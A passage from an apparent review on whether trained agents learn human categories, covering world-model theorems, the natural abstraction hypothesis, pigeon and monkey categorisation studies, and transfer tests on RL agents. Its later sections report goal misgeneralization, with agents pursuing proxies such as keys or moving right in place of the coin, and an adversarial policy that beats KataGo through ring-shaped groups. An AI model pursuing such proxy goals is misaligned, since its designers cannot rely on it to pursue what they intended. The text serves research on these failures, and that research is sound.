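In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a step east on a patch of slippery floor succeeds 70% of the time. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent meets if it presses a blue button and then succeeds in at most k of 100 attempts at the step, or if it presses a red button and then succeeds in more than k. A competent agent presses red when k is 50 and blue when k is 90. It switches when k is close to 70, so its choices reveal the probability without anyone looking inside it.

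The bound on the error tightens slowly as the sequences of sub-goals get longer. For an event with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 with 51 sub-goals and 0.03 with 501. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at 51 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent can remain ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that if all an agent's goals concern only the very next step, its behaviour need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank at the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle longer sequences.

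*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. It also shows that the agent need only be competent at a much smaller set of goals.

The theorem does not, however, show whether the agent's model is divided up as people would divide it. The experimenter supplies the list of states and phrases every bet in terms of them, so the result is a table of probabilities for moving from one listed state to another. If the experimenter listed CoinRun's states as complete screen images, the table would have entries for images but none for "coin". The agent might hold the same knowledge in different forms. It could represent a grid as rows and columns, or as an arbitrary list of cells with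 the probabilities of moving between them. Both predict every step equally well, but only the first has anything that corresponds to "row". Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

In a large environment, a useful model will also leave things out. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. If an agent can predict its world, we still need a further reason to think that good predictors divide the world in the same way before we can conclude that it has our categories.

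### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offered such a reason in 2021 with his natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims. The first is that most systems affect distant things only through a summary much simpler than the system. The second is that these summaries are the categories people use every day. The third is that many different kinds of learners, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

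The argument starts from what information survives over a distance. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and speed. Collisions amplify the slightest uncertainty about them until, very soon, nothing about the original arrangement can be predicted except what the collisions conserve, namely the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. If X is the full state of the gas and Y is something far away, there is a short summary f(X) for which

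P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The summary predicts Y as well as the whole of X does. Likewise, only a gear's angle of rotation matters to the rest of the machine. Since the summary depends on the physics and not on the observer, it should be useful for both a human engineer and a neural network to learn.

Wentworth's early simulations support the first claim. In randomly generated networks of variables, two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared information along only about three to ten dimensions. But people have no concepts for parts of a random network, so these simulations couldn't test whether the summaries are human categories.

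Critics pointed out that even people disagree about how to divide the world into categories. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island, off to one side, and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists, who were used to bird's-eye maps, struggled to understand this. Some thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it doesn't have to exist. If people can navigate the same sea with such different concepts, an artificial agent could presumably have concepts that differ from those of both groups.

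Wentworth answers that the environment offers a limited set of good summaries, and that a person's experience and purposes determine which ones they use. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. He also expects gaps in the set, so that no concept is very close to "tree" but slightly different. John Maxwell, one of the critics, distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, in which each domain has one natural set of concepts, from a weak version, in which it has several useful sets, but few enough that a system which learns many concepts will probably include ours. He rejected the strong version, partly because rival schools within a science describe the same phenomena in different terms. The weak version fits the navigators, but it is less useful to an overseer, since an agent might use only a set that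 people don't.

A similar dispute concerns concepts that change. American law gave landowners everything above their land, without limit, until aircraft made this impractical. On one reading, people's purposes had changed, and the concept of ownership changed with them. Wentworth held instead that people are bad at writing definitions, and that the old rule was a poor definition of a concept they already had. This seems plausible for "tree", because people can examine more trees, but it is harder to accept for ownership, because examining land won't settle who owns the air above it.

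Image classifiers provided a more direct objection. By 2019, researchers had found that networks trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs relied more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely mostly on shape. Defenders replied that these networks saw only still photographs, while people grow up among solid objects that move, and that convolutional filters favour repeating patterns. These explanations are reasonable, but they imply that a learner needs data and an architecture somewhat like ours to arrive at our categories. The CoinRun network also received single still images and used convolutional filters.

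Wentworth accepts that an alien with no interest in anything on the Earth's surface would have no concept of trees. A reward can leave an agent just as indifferent, as the fruit task did with unripe apples and tomatoes. So even if the hypothesis is true, it predicts only that an agent with something close to a human concept will have the concept itself. The CoinRun coin feature also responded to a yellow-brown shape beside a wall, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Coins were presumably almost the only things of that kind the agent had met, so it had little reason to separate two categories that are obvious to us. Wentworth's later work on "natural latents" tries to state exactly when two learners' concepts must correspond.

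### Whether networks converge on each other, and on us

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks trained on varied data come to represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if they differ in architecture or if one learns from images and another from text. One proposed explanation is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well enough for all of them.

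Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this explanation with a world of 5,075 real cities. His networks received only code numbers for cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. They never saw a map or any coordinates. Networks trained on a single type of question had quite different internal arrangements of the cities, sometimes even when the type of question was the same. Networks trained on two or three types were much more alike. In the later layers, their similarity levelled off at about 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, and this held for networks that had no type of question in common. In a network trained on all seven types, a plot of the main directions of variation looked like a map of the world.

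This is good evidence that varied tasks can lead to a shared representation, in this case one that people recognise. But Park had built every question out of the same coordinates, so a map was the obvious thing for the tasks to share. He also used only one architecture. And the map was less unified than it looked. When he added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network on questions about their distances, it couldn't use the new cities for any other type of question. Training on angles worked much better. Including certain types of question in the extra training made the network worse at fitting in the new cities. Park suggests that the network's representations may be "fractured", an idea he takes from Kumar and colleagues, who questioned the optimism behind the Platonic hypothesis in a 2025 paper.

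Different networks could also learn similar features that don't match human concepts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six image models. Two had learned from human category labels, and the other four were foundation models, trained for general use on much larger and more varied collections of images. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders and showed people nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps of where it responded. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. Random clicking would score 50 and perfect prediction 100.

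The models trained on labels scored 80.3 and 86. The foundation models scored 71, 71.4, 79.7 and 80, so two of them almost tied with the weaker label-trained model. The label-trained models also did better when participants described features in words. A model's performance on visual tasks did not predict how well people understood its features, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. People understood features better when the features responded to a small, definite part of the image.

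Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score. Studies in which people only judge whether a feature makes sense, as the two CoinRun raters did, may therefore be unreliable.

Colin and colleagues found no sign that broader training had made features more human, but their models also differed in their training tasks. Training on labels pushes a network directly towards human categories, which could easily outweigh any benefit from more varied images. Isolating the effect of variety in a reward-trained agent would require keeping the reward, algorithm and architecture fixed, as the CoinRun experiment did, but replacing that experiment's raters with a prediction task like the one Colin and colleagues used.

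## Testing a category on new cases: lessons from animal experiments

Testing a learner on new cases shows how it sorts things more directly than asking people whether its features look sensible. Psychologists have done this with animals since the 1960s. An experimenter can reward a pigeon for pecking at pictures of trees but can't tell it that the reward depends on trees. The bird may learn something close to the human concept "tree", or it may learn a proxy feature such as greenness, and its pecking during training can look the same either way.

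### Pigeons and photographs

Most of the early experiments used a go/no-go task. The animal sees one picture at a time and earns food only by responding to pictures from one category. The experimenter compares how often it responds to each kind. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons this way on colour slides, half of which showed one or more people. Delius, Emmerton and colleagues report in *Picture-object recognition in pigeons* that after about 700 trials the birds pecked more at the slides with people. When the birds then saw 80 new slides, they immediately preferred the ones with people. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when it needs one, and Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022) cite this conclusion at the start of their review, *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*.

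Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, tested other categories. Four birds had to pick out pictures with trees, three pictures with water, and four pictures of one woman, taken on and off over about a year. Each experiment used between 1,600 and 1,840 photographs, half of which contained the target. The birds saw 80 photographs per session, for about 30 seconds each. Pecking at a picture with the target brought food at irregular intervals. Pecking at any other picture brought no food and could keep it on the screen for longer. After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions in which every picture was new.

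Food was still available in these sessions, and a bird that has just eaten will peck more. The researchers therefore counted only the pecks before the first reward. They ranked the pictures by pecking rate and calculated

p = U / (n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures with and without the target. U counts the pairs, one picture of each kind, in which the bird pecked faster at the picture with the target. A bird that can't tell the two kinds apart scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The birds averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, about as high as in sessions that included familiar pictures.

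Some of the pictures without the target tested whether the birds had learned something simpler. The tree experiment included a picture of a stick of celery and one of a vine on a cement wall. The experiment with the woman included pictures of her husband wearing her scarf and of a different woman in her flat. At least three of the four birds in each experiment sorted these pictures correctly, so greenness, the scarf and the flat can't fully explain what they had learned.

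The birds also tended to make the same mistakes, often on pictures that people find difficult, such as one in which the trees are barely visible. The researchers then used their own judgement to pick 80 easy and 80 hard pictures for each category. On the hard pictures, nine of the 11 birds fell to roughly chance. On the easy ones, four birds did better than usual, five did about the same, and two failed, both of which had seen the hard pictures the day before. Herrnstein and colleagues took the shared difficulty as evidence that the birds' categories resembled their own. This evidence is fairly weak, because a small, distant or half-hidden tree would be hard to detect by almost any method.

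### What success on new pictures leaves open

Pigeons trained with more pictures per category learn more slowly but do better on new pictures, according to Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*. Delius and colleagues describe a large effect in a task where pigeons had to choose which of two pictures matched a sample. On pictures they had never seen, birds trained with 152 pictures scored 80%, while birds trained with two scored 55%, barely better than guessing.

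Soto and Wasserman's common elements model, which Pusch and colleagues describe, offers an explanation for the benefit of more pictures in a category. A picture activates many visual elements, some common to most members of the category and some found only in that picture. In simplified form, the connection from each active element to the pecking response changes by

Δw = η(r − P)

where P is the reward the bird expects, found by adding up the connections of all the active elements. As in temporal-difference learning, r is the reward and η the step size, but there is no term for future reward. Suppose each of N rewarded pictures has one element that they all share and one of its own. The shared element's connection changes with every picture and the others only with their own, so the shared connection grows N times as large. Learning stops when a picture's two connections add up to 1, which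 leaves the shared one at N/(N + 1). A new member of the category then gets half the full response after training on one picture, and about 95% of it after training on 20.

Now suppose every rewarded picture also contains a patch of blue sky. The connections for sky and for the category grow at the same rate, and both end up at N/(2N + 1), just under half. The bird still gives nearly the full response to new pictures that contain both, so it passes the test. But it also gives almost half the full response to a picture of sky alone. Adding more pictures of the same kind won't change this, just as adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't separate the coin from the wall in CoinRun.

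As Delius and colleagues report, Greene found in 1984 that pigeons able to pick out pictures with people were relying mostly on the background. Edwards and Honig solved this problem in 1987 by photographing each scene with and without a person, so the birds had to use the person to tell the pictures apart. The birds learned quickly when pictures with a person meant food, but when the empty scenes meant food, they learned as slowly as birds that had to memorise random sets of pictures.

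Aust and Huber, whose work Soto and Wasserman review, trained two pigeons to peck at pictures with people and two to peck at pictures without people. All four birds could sort new pictures. They could still sort the training pictures after the researchers cut each one into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, much smaller than a typical face, and shuffled the squares. They did much worse with new pictures shuffled in the same way. The birds had apparently memorised small patches of colour from the training pictures, and these patches survived the shuffling.

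Aust and Huber also pasted people into scenes from the pictures without people. The two birds that had earned food for pecking at pictures of people responded to these much as they did to ordinary pictures of people, even if the person was new and the scene had never brought food. The other two birds responded at a rate between their rates for the two kinds of training picture. With two birds in each group, the difference between the groups is tentative. Still, the first two birds had clearly learned both a general category of people and a lot of detail about particular pictures, and the shuffling test alone would have revealed only the detail.

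The same problem arises with monkeys. In 1988, D'Amato and Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys on pictures with and without people. Collet, Fize and VanRullen (2015), in *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, report that the monkeys transferred well to new pictures if the training set was large enough. The monkeys also responded to some pictures without people, and one possible explanation is that these pictures contained patches of red. Red patches may account for particular mistakes, but they can't explain most of the monkeys' success, since Collet and colleagues also report that D'Amato and Van Sant found colour was not crucial. Confirming the explanation would require adding red patches to pictures the monkeys had sorted correctly.

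Tasks with only two categories make such shortcuts easy. Altschul, Jensen and Terrace (2017) point out in *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* that an "eye detector" would be enough to tell most cats from flowers. They instead showed macaques four pictures at once, each from a different category, and the monkeys had to touch them in a fixed order. A monkey touching them at random would get the order right less than 5% of the time. Three monkeys learned to order photographs of birds, cats, flowers and people. Four others learned to order small fragments of paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and Van Gogh. All seven did much better than chance, although the pictures changed on every trial. The monkeys couldn't have done this with a single cue, but they might have used a handful of cues, such as Van Gogh's brushwork, without having any concept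 of a painter.

### Categories that nobody taught

Some groupings seem to come from the animal's perception and not from the reward. Soto and Wasserman describe an experiment in which Astley and Wasserman rewarded pigeons for pecking at particular photographs from one category, then tested them on other photographs that never brought food. At first the birds pecked more at new members of the rewarded category than at anything else. In another experiment, pigeons that had to memorize individual pictures confused a rewarded picture more often with pictures from the same category than with pictures from other categories.

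Pigeons group pictures by category even when this earns them less food. In a task that Soto and Wasserman describe, each of two categories had its own pair of response keys, and the experimenters divided the category's pictures between them. A bird that guesses among the four keys is right 25% of the time, while one that recognises only the category has two keys to choose from and is right 50% of the time. To get everything right, a bird has to memorise each picture. The pigeons sorted by category first and learned the individual pictures only later.

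Macaques have a similar bias with artificial shapes. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, describe three macaques that sorted shapes into two families, each with a few exceptions that looked as if they belonged to the other. One macaque kept putting the exceptions in the wrong family through 60,000 trials, including about 15,000 on just four exceptions. The other two eventually learned the exceptions. People and pigeons in a comparable task also began by sorting by overall resemblance and memorised the exceptions later. A test early in training can therefore give a different result from one at the end, even if the reward never changes.

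These results concern similarity structure, the fourth respect in which a learner can match people. They show that the pigeons found pictures from the same category more alike than pictures from different categories. But the birds may have relied on visual resemblance alone, since two cats generally look more alike than a cat and a car.

### A difference in how species use rules

Pigeons and primates can also learn the same categories in different ways. Some experiments use striped discs that vary in stripe width and tilt. In one task only the width matters, and in the other the animal has to combine width and tilt. People and macaques find the first task easier, apparently because they look for a rule about a single dimension. The pigeons tested by Smith and colleagues did not find it easier. Soto and Wasserman suggest that learning categories by rules may be a specialisation of primates.

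Testing on new cases matters when the training cases fit more than one category. If the wide-striped discs in training all tilt to the left, a person may sort by width alone, while a pigeon may respond to both width and tilt. They would sort the training discs the same way but disagree about a wide-striped disc that tilts to the right.

### Category learning in monkey neurons

In 2001 Freedman and colleagues looked for a learned category in the brain. They trained monkeys to sort computer-generated animals that blended cats and dogs in various proportions, with the boundary at half and half. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, responded similarly to animals on the same side of the boundary even if they looked quite different, and distinguished animals on opposite sides even if they looked similar. The researchers then retrained one monkey to sort the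 same animals into new categories, and its neurons came to reflect those instead of the old ones.

This is good evidence that reward can shape an internal category, because the experimenters chose the boundary and the retraining moved it. The visual cortex groups many objects in similar ways in monkeys and people, even when they are only looking, so the monkeys may already have had a general category of cats. But they couldn't have learned from that category where to divide a continuous blend. Recordings alone show only that the category can be read from the neurons, not that the monkey uses those neurons to choose.

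### Similar accuracy with different cues

In Collet and colleagues' own experiment, two macaques and 15 people saw pictures for a twentieth of a second each and had to respond if a picture contained an animal. The monkeys were right 75.9% and 87.9% of the time, and the people 78.4%. These figures are a poor guide to whether the two species saw the pictures in the same way, partly because the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty to hold each participant's accuracy on pictures with animals near 70%.

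The backgrounds were more informative. Some were photographs of natural or man-made scenes, and others were visual noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail but no recognisable content. Both species did better when an animal appeared in a natural scene or an object in a man-made one. On the noise, the monkeys still did better when the mixture of detail suited the animal or object, but the people's advantage disappeared or reversed. The monkeys seem to have used a statistical property of the background that did not help the people.

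Animals can also learn human categories that matter in medicine. In 2015 Levenson and colleagues showed that pigeons could learn to tell benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images. The birds had no medical knowledge, so they must have relied on visual cues that correlate with the diagnosis. We can't infer from their accuracy whether those cues would also work on images from another laboratory.

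In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a cue disappears. They used ultrasound videos of hearts, half normal and half abnormal. An abnormal heart usually contracts less, so its main pumping chamber changes less in size. A neural network had marked this chamber in each video with a red overlay that grew and shrank with it. Nobody told the participants which part of the video mattered.

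The task was hard for people. After 300 trials, 28 of the 62 students trained with the overlay reached 60% accuracy in both categories, compared with 16 of the 63 trained without it. Twelve of the successful students trained with the overlay then saw videos without it. They did worse than before, but still better than chance, even on hearts they had never seen.

All four pigeons reached 70% accuracy in both categories with the overlay, after 42 to 90 daily sessions. They could also classify new videos, as long as these had the overlay. When Orr and colleagues removed it from familiar videos, the birds mostly chose "normal", so their accuracy rose slightly on normal hearts and fell below chance on abnormal ones. The researchers then faded the overlay by 10% at a time. Only one bird got as far as videos with no overlay, and it never reached 70% on them.

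The birds may have erred in this direction because they had learned to respond to how small the red patch became. The patch shrinks more in a normal heart, so a bird using this cue might treat a video with no red as normal. Orr and colleagues' data can't confirm this, but showing the birds red patches of different sizes without a heart could test it.

The comparison between species is uneven, because the transfer result for people includes only those who had learned the task, while the result for pigeons includes every bird. The pigeons had also spent weeks with the overlay, compared with one short session for the students. Even so, the birds' success on new videos was little evidence of whether they could do the task without the red patch.

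### Designing a transfer test

A transfer test starts with a list of proxy features. The experimenter then needs two kinds of case for each one. For pictures of people, some of them might be:

| Proxy feature | Person without the proxy | Proxy without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of red | Someone dressed in grey | A red car |
| Type of scene | Someone pasted into a scene from the other set | A usual scene with the person removed |
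| Eyes | Someone seen from behind | A cat facing the camera |

A learner that has the category should respond to the middle column and not to the last, while one that has learned a proxy should do the reverse for that row. Many learners will fall somewhere between, as the model with the blue sky did, so it helps to record the strength of the response as well as the choice. It also helps to combine proxies. Delius and colleagues report that when von Fersen and Lea trained pigeons on photographs of buildings that varied in five ways, several birds used only some of the five properties, which an average over the birds would have hidden.

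Animals must not be able to learn the correct responses from the test itself. Aust and Huber gave neither food nor a penalty for the pictures in their first transfer test, and Orr and colleagues rewarded the pigeons whichever button they chose. Withholding food can cause a problem, because animals notice which pictures never earn it. In Astley and Wasserman's experiment, the preference for new members of the category faded as the birds gained experience with them. Experimenters therefore usually mix a few test pictures into many ordinary trials, as Orr and colleagues did when they put 20 among 100.

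The experimenter should then study the errors as closely as the score. If half the hearts are normal, a bird that always chooses "normal" will score 50%, like one that guesses, but all its mistakes will be abnormal hearts that it called normal. If a mistake suggests a new proxy, the experimenter can add it to the list and build new cases to check it. No finite list rules out every alternative, but each round narrows down the categories that could explain the learner's choices.

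Some of this testing is easier with an artificial agent. An experimenter can freeze the agent's weights during the test, so that withholding the reward doesn't teach it anything lasting. The experimenter can also give different tests to identical copies of the agent. The agent's past experience is on record too, which helps in working out where a category came from. The two macaques in Collet and colleagues' experiment had watched wildlife documentaries years earlier, which may have helped them form the category "animal".

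The analogy fails in a more important way, because an animal starts with a visual system shaped by evolution. Soto and Wasserman think that category training in pigeons probably changes which visual signals drive the response, not the signals themselves. Herrnstein and colleagues considered whether pigeons inherit a readiness to group trees, water or people, but noted that this would not explain how the birds recognise them. A network that starts with random weights, as many game-playing agents do, has to learn both to see and to act from the same reward. The pigeons' success therefore doesn't show that reward alone would produce such categories.

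We also can't assume that an animal sees what we see in a picture. Delius and colleagues point out that photographs reproduce colour and depth in ways designed for human eyes, and that the ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 310 million years ago. A pigeon that fails to recognise a tree in a photograph might still recognise a real tree. An agent that has only ever received images can't be tested on the real object in this way.

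## Testing agents in changed environments

Researchers can give an artificial agent much the same transfer test they give a pigeon. They train it in one version of a game, freeze its weights, and let it play another version in which a proxy feature no longer coincides with the intended category. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO to train agents on four tasks adapted from Procgen.

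| Task | Intended category in training | Proxy feature | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin, always at the right-hand end | Right-hand end | Coin anywhere in the level | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze 1 | Cheese, always in the top right corner | Top right corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| Maze 2 | Yellow diagonal line, anywhere | Yellow | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
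| Keys and chests | Chests, each of which takes a key to open, with twice as many chests as keys | Keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

### The moved coin

The score alone is misleading in CoinRun because the coin often lies on the way to the far end of the level, so an agent can get it without seeking it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and kept moving to the right after passing it.

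An agent that runs to the right-hand end could be moving right or heading for the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, so its policy was to move right, not to go to the wall. Its value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and the value function shared most of a network, but they relied on different proxies instead of the coin.

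The agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In the first maze, agents needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. It is therefore hard to predict how often a proxy has to fail in training before an agent stops relying on it.

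### Lacking a category or pursuing something else

An agent that runs past a coin may not distinguish coins from the scenery, or it may distinguish them but pursue something else.

The keys-and-chests agent is a fairly clear case of the second failure. It could tell keys from chests, since it went out of its way for keys and left chests for later, but it treated keys as worth collecting for their own sake. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the proxy as a goal that rewards keys as well as chests. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, pursuing this goal looks almost the same as pursuing the intended one, because the agent needs all the keys anyway. With 10 keys and 3 chests, at least seven of the keys are unnecessary, and collecting them wastes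 time.

The result from the second maze is less clear. The agent must have registered colour, but we can't tell whether it registered shape. Choosing the gem was also not clearly a mistake. A person who had earned points only for yellow lines might choose the yellow gem too, and the researchers didn't test any people. The result counts as a mismatch only if the human concept used for comparison is "line".

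In CoinRun, the agent in which researchers had earlier found a coin feature also ran past the coin when Langosco's team moved it. The team then searched again for features, using levels with moved coins, and found none that detected coins regardless of their surroundings. They considered this inconclusive, but it suggests that the "coin feature" may have represented something narrower, such as a coin in its usual place.

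An agent can also fail simply because it can't cope with the new situation. To separate this from competent pursuit of the wrong thing, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other that it is a "device" d, a fixed rule that links what it observes to an action:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

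Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. If the agent scores badly but p_agt is larger than p_dev, it is competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid, with paths they had constructed. For a path that led to the goal's old position, −log p was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, which makes goal pursuit about eight million times more likely. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which makes the device about 20 times more likely. The calculation is impractical for large environments. It also can't distinguish an agent that doesn't recognise coins from one that recognises them but ignores them, because both would take the same path.

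### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can play well without the category "ball" by watching the opponent's paddle instead. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball, and in a sample of play the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

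They noticed this because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. A concept bottleneck forces a model to base its output on quantities that have human names. Their version works in stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects in the frame with properties such as position and size. In most of the experiments, this information came from the game's memory.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
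3. A small network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these numbers.
4. An algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers.

In one Pong frame, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers then hid the opponent, which kept playing invisibly, both the bottleneck agent and ordinary deep networks fell to about the level of random play. Heat maps of the ordinary networks had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. Such a map can show that the ball matters to the output, but not how the agent uses it.

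Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could itself hurt the agent's play. A cleaner test keeps the opponent visible but freezes it while the ball approaches the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report the results as points won minus points lost, which can range from −21 to 21. DQN fell from 19 to −15 and PPO from 18 to −15. IMPALA, another method that trains a policy and a value function together, fell only from 9 to 6, so the agents don't all depend equally on the opponent's paddle.

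The bottleneck made the repair simple. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the agent's list of objects. Agents trained without it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents trained with it, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. Rewarding agents for keeping their paddle level with the ball also worked.

These repairs need someone who knows which concept to remove or reward. The bottleneck also can't show whether reward alone would produce human concepts, because the designers supply them. It does show that an agent can be given "ball" as an input and still base its play on something else.

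### Simplified Atari games

The frozen opponent is one of a collection of modifications to Atari games. The first release, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 on over 33. The software changes values in the game's memory during play. Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that make a game easier or hardly affect its difficulty, because an agent that fails at a harder game may simply not be skilled enough to play it.

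Some of their scores before and after the change were:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

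In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the traffic was stopped, DQN never got the chicken across, though a person would find this trivial. In Breakout, PPO played as well as before with red bricks but could hardly play with a red paddle and ball, so its trouble was with recognising those two objects, not with red in general. PPO saw the game in greyscale, so for it the paddle and ball had changed only in shade.

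To check that the changes really were harmless to people, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 participants online. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The researchers measured the change in performance as

[(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

where S and S′ are the scores in the original and changed games, and R and R′ are the scores of a player that acts at random. A result of −100% means that a player has sunk to the random player's level. People improved at 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

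The comparison somewhat favours people. They always played the changed game last, after more practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen. Practice may account for part of the human improvement, but it can hardly explain why an agent can no longer cross an empty road.

A fall in score does not always mean that the agent lacks a category. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and other dangers, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent had lost its main source of points and had never had much incentive to look for the joey. Some simplifications raised scores. In Star Gunner, DQN's score roughly quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still.

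Giving agents a list of objects instead of raw pixels made them largely immune to colour changes. The decision-tree agents from the Pong study lost less than 30% of their performance on nine of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still caused large losses, even when people had supplied the object categories.

### Looking for hidden objects

People also have the concept of an object that continues to exist when it is out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. Researchers can give agents and children the same tasks in the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena for tests borrowed from animal psychology. In a typical task, a reward rolls behind a wall and the player has to find it.

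An agent that fails such a task may be steering badly. The experimenter can check this by testing it in the same arena with the reward visible. If it succeeds there and fails only when the wall hides the reward, poor steering is an unlikely explanation.

Even if an agent passed the test, that would not by itself show that its network represents a hidden object, because an agent that keeps heading for the spot where the reward vanished will often find it anyway. A better test would make the agent turn away first, or let the reward roll on behind the wall to a different exit.

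### Living groups in Go

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human but lacks part of a concept that amateurs have. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, no matter how they play. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. It was also trained to predict which player would own each point, which is close to predicting which groups are alive.

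Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures that group. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much the program looks ahead. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million visits, it still lost 72% of games.

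The opponent is a poor player that loses to amateurs, so general strength can't explain its wins. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance. People have since used the method against several other leading programs. KataGo is excellent at judging whether ordinary groups are alive, but it misjudges ring-shaped groups that amateurs judge easily.

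*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) concludes that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which may be too strong. Wang and colleagues had compared KataGo's activations for a ring with those for a position in which a single stone broke the ring, and found that a few channels in one layer differed clearly. The network may encode something about the ring but wrongly predict whether it can survive.

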